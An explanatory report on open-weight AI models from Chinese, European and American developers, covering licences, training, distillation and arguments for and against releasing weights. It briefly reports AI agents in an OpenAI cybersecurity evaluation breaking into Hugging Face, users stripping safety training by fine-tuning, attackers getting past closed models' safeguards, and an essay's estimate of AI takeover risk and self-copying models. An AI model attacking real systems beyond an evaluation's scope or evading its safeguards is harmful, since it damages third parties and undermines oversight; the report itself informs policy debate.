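# Open-weight AI models from China and Europe: capability, distillation and safety oversight

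## What open-weight models are and who makes them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can use it only through an app or programming interface. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. The main European developer is Mistral, in Paris.

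### Weights and what downloading them allows

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program for combining them. The program splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through many layers of arithmetic in which the weights act as multipliers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights contain nearly everything the developer paid for in training, so anyone with a copy of them effectively has the model.

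With that file, a person can run the model on their own machines, without an account and without anyone else seeing what they ask. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. They can merge two fine-tuned versions of the same model, usually by averaging their weights in some way, to get a model with some of the abilities of both. They can also republish the result or rent out access to it.

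Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had outrun its computing capacity, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). It released the model's weights on 27 July, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). After that, the supply of K3 no longer depended on how many chips Moonshot had.

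The developer gives up control in exchange. A company that serves a model can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and replace the model overnight. These safeguards do not apply to copies that other people run themselves. During a preview of its newest model, Large 4, Mistral noticed that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and it promised to tighten the safeguards over the following months. Mistral cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. As KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) points out, anyone running one gets the improvements only by choosing to install a newer version.

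Open-weight models are free to download, but running the largest ones requires buying or renting a server full of expensive chips. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, which take up some 500 gigabytes even when heavily compressed to four bits each, far more than any desktop graphics card can hold. The compressed version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, and the standard version needs eight B300s, according to KIberblick. Small models can run on consumer hardware. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, runs with compression on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！* (2026).

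### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which overstates what most developers publish. Open-source software lets people read, change and share the code from which the program was built. Weights are closer to the finished program, because a user can run and alter them without knowing how they were produced. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

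Few leading models come close. According to Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a regular survey of open releases, Nvidia is the main exception among large companies because it publishes a detailed technical report and most of the training data for its Nemotron models. They also note that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi published some of the practice environments it used to train MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which they call rare for a model of its scale.

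The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters legally in Europe, where the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some obligations. Constantin (2026) argued in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may not qualify because of its licence, even though anyone can download its weights.

### Licences

Many open-weight models use one of two old software licences, MIT or Apache 2.0. Neither restricts what people can use a model for. The MIT licence lets people use, change, sell and redistribute the material as long as they pass on the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 allows much the same, but it also explicitly grants patent rights and requires people to mark the files they have changed.

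Newer licences restrict some uses, mostly by companies that would compete with the developer in selling access to the model. Mistral's licence for Large 4 is based on the MIT text and permits commercial use, modification and further training. Its restriction, which KIberblick explains in detail, applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, where outside customers reach the model through a hosted endpoint and largely control its inputs. A company of any size in that business needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use. A firm that runs Large 4 internally, or builds it into one fixed feature of a product, does not need one. Cases in between are unclear because the licence does not define when customers have "meaningful control over the inputs".

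Moonshot set a different threshold for Kimi K3. It requires an agreement only once a corporate group's revenue reaches $20 million, but very large products must also display the model's name. Z.ai has also written its own terms, and lists *GLM-5.3* under a "glm-5.3" licence on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights. Brand and Lambert see a drift towards "bespoke and exclusionary" licences, and find it notable that DeepSeek has stayed with the MIT licence.

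Licence terms matter a good deal to a cloud company with lawyers and assets, but they matter much less for safety, because an anonymous person misusing a downloaded model has little reason to fear being sued for breaching them.

### How developers train them

In **pretraining**, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its weights so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token. This stage has usually taken most of the computing power. It produces a base model that can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

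**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand well-answered medical questions. It costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining does, so outsiders can afford it. They can use it to undo the developer's choices as well as add to them.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers now get large gains from this stage alone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. Mistral spent three extra weeks on reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of Large 4, and Stanciuc reports that the model's score on one coding test rose from 28% to 41%.

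A **reasoning trace** is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, tends to make these traces longer and more useful. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see the whole trace, but companies with closed models often show users only a summary.

**Distillation** means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Strictly, the student learns from the teacher's internal probabilities, which requires access to the model itself, but most people now also count training on the teacher's written answers. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, would also count using a stronger model to grade a weaker one's output. The best-known disputes concern Chinese student models and American teacher models, but Brand and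 Lambert note that the American company Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models.

### The developers and their current models

China's lead in this field is recent. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, many Chinese developers began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). That changed within about two years. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that produces reasoning traces. Its combination of ability and low cost shocked investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of value in US stock market history. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company that had kept its models closed, later began releasing the weights of some of its flagship models.

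The table lists the newest open-weight release from each of seven developers as of early December 2026. Most of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, to process each token. Memory needs depend largely on the total number of parameters, and computation per token on the number of active ones. The entries for DeepSeek, Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection come from Brand and Lambert, and those for Mistral from KIberblick. Alibaba's come from Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, Moonshot's size from scaling01, and Z.ai's from ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

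| Developer | Country | Newest open-weight release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash-1017 (October 2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | MIT |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-35B-A3B (December 2026) | about 35 billion, plus 20.5 billion for embeddings | about 3.8 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2.8 trillion | – | Moonshot's own for K3; – for K3.1 Pro |
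| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 (announced August 2026) | 753 billion | – | Z.ai's own |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 (October 2026) | about 1 trillion | 49 billion | Mistral's own, adapted from MIT |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (autumn 2026) | 120 billion | 12 billion | – |
| Reflection | US | Beam 1.0 (autumn 2026) | 501 billion | 23 billion | Apache 2.0 |

MiniMax also publishes weights. Its M2, from October 2025, had 230 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. Several American companies better known for closed models publish weights too. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, and Mistral compares Large 4 with open models that include Meta's Muse Spark Open and Google's Gemma-4-31B.

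The parameter counts are not strictly comparable, because developers differ on whether to include embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters without its embeddings and output layer, and 52 billion with them. Some recent designs also use the same weights more than once, so they do more computing per token than their size suggests. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 passes each token through 28 of its layers twice, and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times.

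These companies release the weights of some flagships but not others. Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, and Moonshot has put Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The K3 line is the largest among open-weight models, at almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Alibaba's best model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters and came out on 16 November 2026. It is available only through Alibaba's own services, which is a break with earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan (*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). In July, Alibaba had said it would soon release the weights of Qwen3.8, a model of the same size (TechNode, *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters*, 2026). The small Qwen4-35B-A3B is the only open member of the Qwen4 family so far, though the Qwen team says more will follow.

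GLM-5.4 is harder to classify as open or closed. Z.ai launched it as a service in November 2026 and said it would publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison 2026, *GLM-5.4*). On 2 December Mistral began offering the model from its European data centres, where it hosts what it calls "select 3rd party, open-weight models", but its announcement mentions no public download.

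Such delays have become common. Kimi K3 was available only as a service for about ten days, and Mistral Large 4 for just over three weeks. Until its weights are released, an "open-weight" model is in practice closed, and its developer can still decide not to release them.

People who study these releases fall roughly into three camps. One holds that developers should keep publishing weights, because open models spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few companies from controlling it. Another would offer the most dangerous models only through a service, since developers can't take weights back once they publish them. A third worries less about openness in general than about Chinese models and the consequences of depending on them. Much of the disagreement is about facts. If open models trail the frontier (the most capable models publicly available) by only a few months, a developer that withholds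 its weights delays the spread of those capabilities only briefly, unless other developers withhold theirs too. If safeguards can be removed cheaply, a developer's safety training won't stop a determined user from doing harm. And if Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation from American models, governments have a point of control they would otherwise lack. It also matters how these companies trained strong models on limited computing power, and how much harm people have done with those models.

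## The case for releasing weights

Some companies, academics and officials want developers to keep publishing weights. Their broadest recent statement is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter whose signatories include Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Meta and Microsoft. Some of these supporters stand to gain. Nvidia, for example, is betting that customisable models will sell more of its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Stanford HAI found that researchers at Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek see open releases as a way to earn credibility abroad, and that many of them also argue that wide access keeps innovation going.

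The main official document in favor of releasing weights is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote on President Biden's orders. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

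### Cost and control of data

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report warning against Chinese models. But they also found that American companies were adopting the models because of their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative.

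Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, at 60% of the price. In another of Mozilla's comparisons, an open model was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Krikorian is an advocate for open models and his figure is an upper bound, but the House chairmen also say that American developers struggle to match Chinese prices.

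Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, gives some idea of the demand for open-weight models. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run models on their own machines. On Hugging Face, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers, according to Stanford HAI. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the House report put the Chinese share on the leading repository at 41% over the past year. Downloads are also a crude measure, since one download can serve millions of people or nobody.

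The House investigators looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low for a company of its size, so the count reflects how widely its engineers experiment more than how much they depend on any one model. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The third company, Anysphere, built the main model in its Cursor coding tool by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code, according to Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash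 run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026).

A hospital or bank that runs a model locally can also process confidential records without sending them to the developer. NTIA counted this among the main benefits. The House chairmen accept that running Chinese models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

Models with free weights still cost money to run. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, making it the most common one, while 17% complained about the models' performance. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling. A company with little traffic may spend more on engineers to keep the server running than it saves by using the cheaper model.

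### Independence from suppliers

A company that builds on a closed model depends on the developer's prices, rules and willingness to keep the model available. The signatories of NVIDIA's letter want customers to know "that they will not become locked into a single provider". A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does later. When DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026, anyone with the weights could keep running the model at their own expense. The MIT licence also lets other companies host DeepSeek's models.

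Switching models still takes work. DoorDash told investigators that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, but that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

In Europe the same argument is about sovereignty. The strongest closed models are American, so a European ministry that uses them depends on American companies and, through them, on the US government. With open weights, it can run a model on machines in Europe and under European law, even if the model is Chinese or American. Switzerland has gone further by building a national model. According to Mozilla, a public consortium there trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

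The benefits of releasing weights are hard to quantify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, but it found few studies of open-weight AI itself.

Downloaded weights also go out of date, and a country that cannot train its own models depends on others to release newer ones. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, and the House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Sarvam, an Indian start-up with backing to build a sovereign model, faced criticism in November 2026 for reselling DeepSeek's, Constantin reported.

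Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who tracks open models, argues in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* that the United States should train more of its own. His plan led to the ATOM Project, a campaign for several American laboratories to train open models with 10,000 or more leading-edge chips. Lambert, quoted by Willison, also says people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. Open weights give those companies independence only if developers outside China also release good models.

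### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its answers. They read the numbers that pass between its layers, change some of them and see how the output changes. A commercial API usually returns only text and perhaps a few probabilities, so outsiders need the weights to do this work.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives two further reasons. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and outsiders can then no longer repeat experiments on them. Their safety filters can also hinder legitimate work. One group of researchers wanted to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

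Released weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission. A company can close a tester's account, but it can't cut off someone who runs their own copy under the MIT licence. Outside tests are useful because developers' own results are not always reliable. Stanford HAI notes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, found that many leading models performed differently under independent verification than in their developers' reports.

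The weights are not enough for some research, such as tracing a bias back to the training data, which few developers publish. Other research doesn't require public release, because a developer could give vetted outsiders private access, an option NTIA described. But the developer would then choose who examines its model.

### Defenders without access to closed models

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with closed models through their providers' services. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. This also kept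 the attackers' data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company.

The attackers turned out to be agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR described in August. In this case, a ban on open weights would have taken a tool away from the defender without stopping the attack.

One incident is weak evidence, and Hugging Face is far better equipped than most victims to get a large model running quickly. Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. But a team without that clearance on the day of an attack would still be blocked, which is why Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure beforehand. NTIA argued more generally in 2024 that a model able to find weaknesses for attackers can also find them for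 defenders. It added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, which limits how much open models contribute.

### Concentration of power

If a few companies control the best models, they decide what those models will and won't do for everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model sets its rules alone, whereas anyone can retrain an open model to follow different ones. They also worry about monoculture, in which many products depend on the same model and share its faults. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that put a huge number of computers at risk at once because so many used Intel or ARM-based processors.

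Open weights do much more to spread control over how people use models than over who can make them. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will much reduce concentration among suppliers of chips and computing power. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, can therefore support open weights with little risk to its position. Open weights also do not guarantee variety. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base model.

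### How much risk a release adds

These benefits have to be weighed against the risk of misuse. Advocates of open models usually respond by asking how much harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, older software or a web search, which Kapoor and colleagues call the marginal risk. A model adds little risk by explaining something already on Wikipedia, even if the explanation sounds alarming.

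They propose six steps for assessing it. One of their own examples, fake sexual images of real people, shows how the steps work:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one bot on the messaging app Telegram had generated more than 100,000 by 2020.
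3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals between them.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. They did, because people could fine-tune an image model on a particular person, and non-experts could then use the result. Closed services could at least enforce some limits.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. The models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is unrealistic, but authorities and platforms can go after versions tailored for abuse.
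6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. New laws, for instance, may achieve little where images spread through anonymous or encrypted channels.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, but not in automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had good tools for those searches, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open one. They were writing in early 2024, however, and assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own, so the 2024 conclusion may no longer hold.

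The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies had not shown how much open models added to the dangers, though the dangers could still be real. The researchers acknowledge that their test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The main objection is that small increments can add up. Suppose a government allows any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than 3 percentage points compared with the models already available. Ten successive releases that each add 2 points would all pass, and together they would raise the chance by 20 points. NTIA's version of the test has this weakness because it counts only what future models add to those already released. The agency did warn that releasing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally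 unsafe ones exist.

Measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, would catch the build-up across successive releases. This makes more sense for a government than for a single developer, because a government can affect the whole series by setting rules for many developers.

Both baselines also depend on evidence that may come too late. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet as evidence of safety, because capabilities are advancing quickly. NTIA conceded that proof of a serious risk might emerge only after a model's release, when nobody can take the weights back.

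## The case for withholding the most dangerous weights

Most people who want to withhold weights would withhold only those of models that cross a danger threshold. They argue that once a model can do something like help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer should offer it only as a service. The same rule would apply to American, Chinese and European developers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this position in July 2026. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban on Chinese ones. But he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would show whether a particular open model was too risky. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers and would gain if they had to hold models back, though its own models would face the same tests.

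Much of the factual basis for this case comes from people with less at stake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts. They recommend no particular policy but find that outsiders can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones, that the use of open-weight models is harder to monitor, and that nobody can recall them once released.

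### What a developer gives up

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of its Claude models over the previous eight months. One case was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic disrupted the campaign. *Threat Intelligence* describes the company's usual process. Investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing and, if possible, identify them, then ban the accounts and strengthen the safeguards. Where appropriate, Anthropic also shares its findings with the authorities and other companies.

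Suppose the same group had instead downloaded an equally capable open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The table shows what would have happened to each of the developer's controls.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can check requests for signs of an attack | The developer sees nothing |
| Filters | Separate programs can block dangerous requests and answers | The group can run the model without them |
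| Account bans | The provider can cut the group off | The group needs no account |
| Patches | The provider can fix a weakness for every user at once | The group can keep the old version |
| Incident response | Investigators can reconstruct what the group did and alert the authorities | Any records are on the group's own machines |
| Recall | The provider can withdraw the model | The copy keeps working |

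A model's training to refuse harmful requests comes with the weights, but users can try to undo it with further training. The victims' security teams and the police can still act, as can a cloud company if the attackers rent its servers. Anthropic's controls gave the company a way to notice and intervene, but they did not keep the group from using Claude in the first place.

### Why release is irreversible

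A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't undo a release. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined user can still get a copy from someone who kept one.

This asymmetry makes waiting valuable when a developer expects to learn something. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would do $100 billion more harm than good, and six months of testing would settle the question. Releasing it now carries an expected loss of $5 billion. Waiting forfeits six months of benefits in the 95% of cases where the model is fine. With these invented numbers, the developer should wait unless those benefits are worth more than about $5.3 billion.

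The calculation assumes that tests can show whether a model is safe, which is doubtful. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (recounted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The same month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that waits for proof of safety may therefore never get it.

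Delaying a release can also do permanent harm. If a hospital loses records in an attack because it lacked a good defensive tool, releasing the weights later does not restore them. Closed weights can leak, too. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would get the model without the safeguards built into the hosted service, so developers who withhold weights also need to secure them well.

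### Withholding as a way to buy time

Even guarding a model perfectly only delays the spread of its capabilities, because other developers eventually match it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), pointed out that the best models cost more and more to train, while any given level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Permanently keeping a capability from terrorists would therefore require controlling first the big data centres and eventually everyone's computers, which Toner thinks would be both oppressive and ineffective.

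She suggests treating the lag between the most advanced models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Companies could build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and governments could help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security. To guard against biological attacks, governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and require companies that make DNA to screen orders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work on adaptation alongside efforts to change what models can do.

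Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new frontier models closed for a while, which delays widespread access to their capabilities. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier.

Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic initially limited access to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies so that they could address the risks. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, even Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for American open models, called it a "total blessing" that open developers take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's capabilities.

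How much a head start is worth depends on who uses the time better. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled a developer that gives selected defenders a model at once and publishes the weights τ years later. The defenders need a random amount of time, 1/μ years on average, to put protections in place. Skilled adversaries need 1/λ years on average to get an equivalent model some other way, for example by theft, distillation or waiting for a foreign release. If each side's chance of finishing stays constant over time, the probability that the defenders finish before both the adversaries and the public release is

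μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Whether a head start works depends on the defenders' chance of beating the adversaries if the weights are never released, and on the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries just over a year, so a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If adversaries need only four months, the figure falls to 45%, and a longer head start barely helps.

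Commey also asks whom withholding delays. A state agency or rich criminal group may find a substitute sooner than a small hospital can, in which case withholding can delay defenders more than attackers. Amateur attackers have few other ways to get a dangerous capability, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a public release. Withholding therefore makes most sense against dangers that come from large numbers of people with few resources.

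Commey's simulations show the same pattern. Permanent restriction was the best policy in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, compared with 31% for a head start followed by release and 44% for immediate release with safeguards. In the quarter of combinations with the most amateur misuse, permanent restriction was best 38% of the time, compared with 2.5% in the quarter with the least. These shares depend heavily on the ranges of assumptions Commey chose, so they are not probabilities.

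### What changes when the lag shrinks

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That gives governments so little time that they have to start preparing for a capability when they see it coming, before any model has it.

A company can sometimes patch a software flaw in days, but Amodei expects defences against engineered pandemic viruses to take years even in the best case. A lag of a few months before release might give cyber defenders a useful head start, but it would do little for biological defence. A developer worried about biological weapons therefore has more reason to keep the weights closed until better protections exist.

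A short lag also makes each developer more dependent on the others. The first company to publish a model above the threshold ends the buffer, however careful its competitors are. This is why Amodei wants the tests to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China's own interests.

For some capabilities, almost no buffer may be left. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Mythos's published examples with smaller public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). Reproducing a known result is easier than finding it first, so the smaller models were not necessarily as capable. But Aisle's work suggests that withholding Mythos kept less from attackers than the announcement implied.

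Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also does not claim that her argument addresses the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

### Hardware, closed models and enforcement

Supporters of open weights reply that a download is useless without the machines and skill to run it. Lambert guessed that a model of about eight trillion parameters, his rough estimate of Mythos's size, would need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of about $10,000 a day. Most amateurs could not afford that, and they are the people whom withholding the weights would delay most.

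But a state or a successful ransomware gang can easily afford $10,000 a day, and smaller models, which need far fewer chips, keep getting better. Attackers can also rent access from a company that hosts an open model, although that company could then monitor them. Hardware costs are a good reason to expect less misuse of the largest models for now, but they will limit misuse of any particular capability for only a few years.

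Closed models are misused too. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past closed models' safeguards at a high rate. These findings weaken the claim that closed weights keep a model out of criminal hands. Releasing weights may still add risk, but the two kinds of misuse are hard to compare, because Anthropic could count these accounts only by monitoring them, and no developer can make a similar count for downloaded copies.

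Another objection is that limits on releasing weights would be hard to enforce. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that controls on nuclear weapons have taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas weights are just a file. The comparison is a strong argument against trying to stop the spread of AI forever, but a weaker one against asking a few large developers to delay a release.

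### How high to set the threshold

Since the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, many developers have published safety policies built on if-then commitments, which require them to add specified safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of ability in a risky field. Crossing a lower threshold might limit access to verified users, while crossing a higher one might rule out a public release. According to Zhang, nearly all of these policies cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but nobody knows whether companies would follow them under pressure.

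The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a similar arrangement for open models, with stricter conditions for more advanced ones. It suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes. All these schemes give someone the power to decide who gets the best models, and Schneier on Security argues that such decisions are too important to leave to one company.

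If the threshold for withholding weights is too low, society loses the benefits of openness for little gain in safety. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, is a rare attempt to quantify both the benefits and the risks. It estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of these come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. The estimate is very uncertain. The essay puts the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, but 0.1% would give only 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires roughly three times that chance or deadlier outbreaks.

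The author estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, but still concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. The author sees a roughly 30% chance that AI systems eventually take over, and thinks open weights reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. The author therefore favors a higher threshold for withholding weights, perhaps at models that speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50% or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

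That conclusion depends on how much safety research needs the largest open models. One commenter said that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's full-size models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which become dangerous later than large ones. If that is right, a developer could withhold its largest model and publish the small ones without hindering research much. The essay's author agreed that the benefit was uncertain, but expected researchers to move to somewhat bigger models over time.

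## The case that Chinese models bring risks of their own

A rule based on what a model can do would treat Chinese, American and French models alike. Many US officials and some researchers think a model's origin matters too. In their joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China argue that the Chinese state helps keep Chinese models cheap, that customers come to depend on them, that the models spread under other names, and that their developers answer to Beijing.

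The committees' chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

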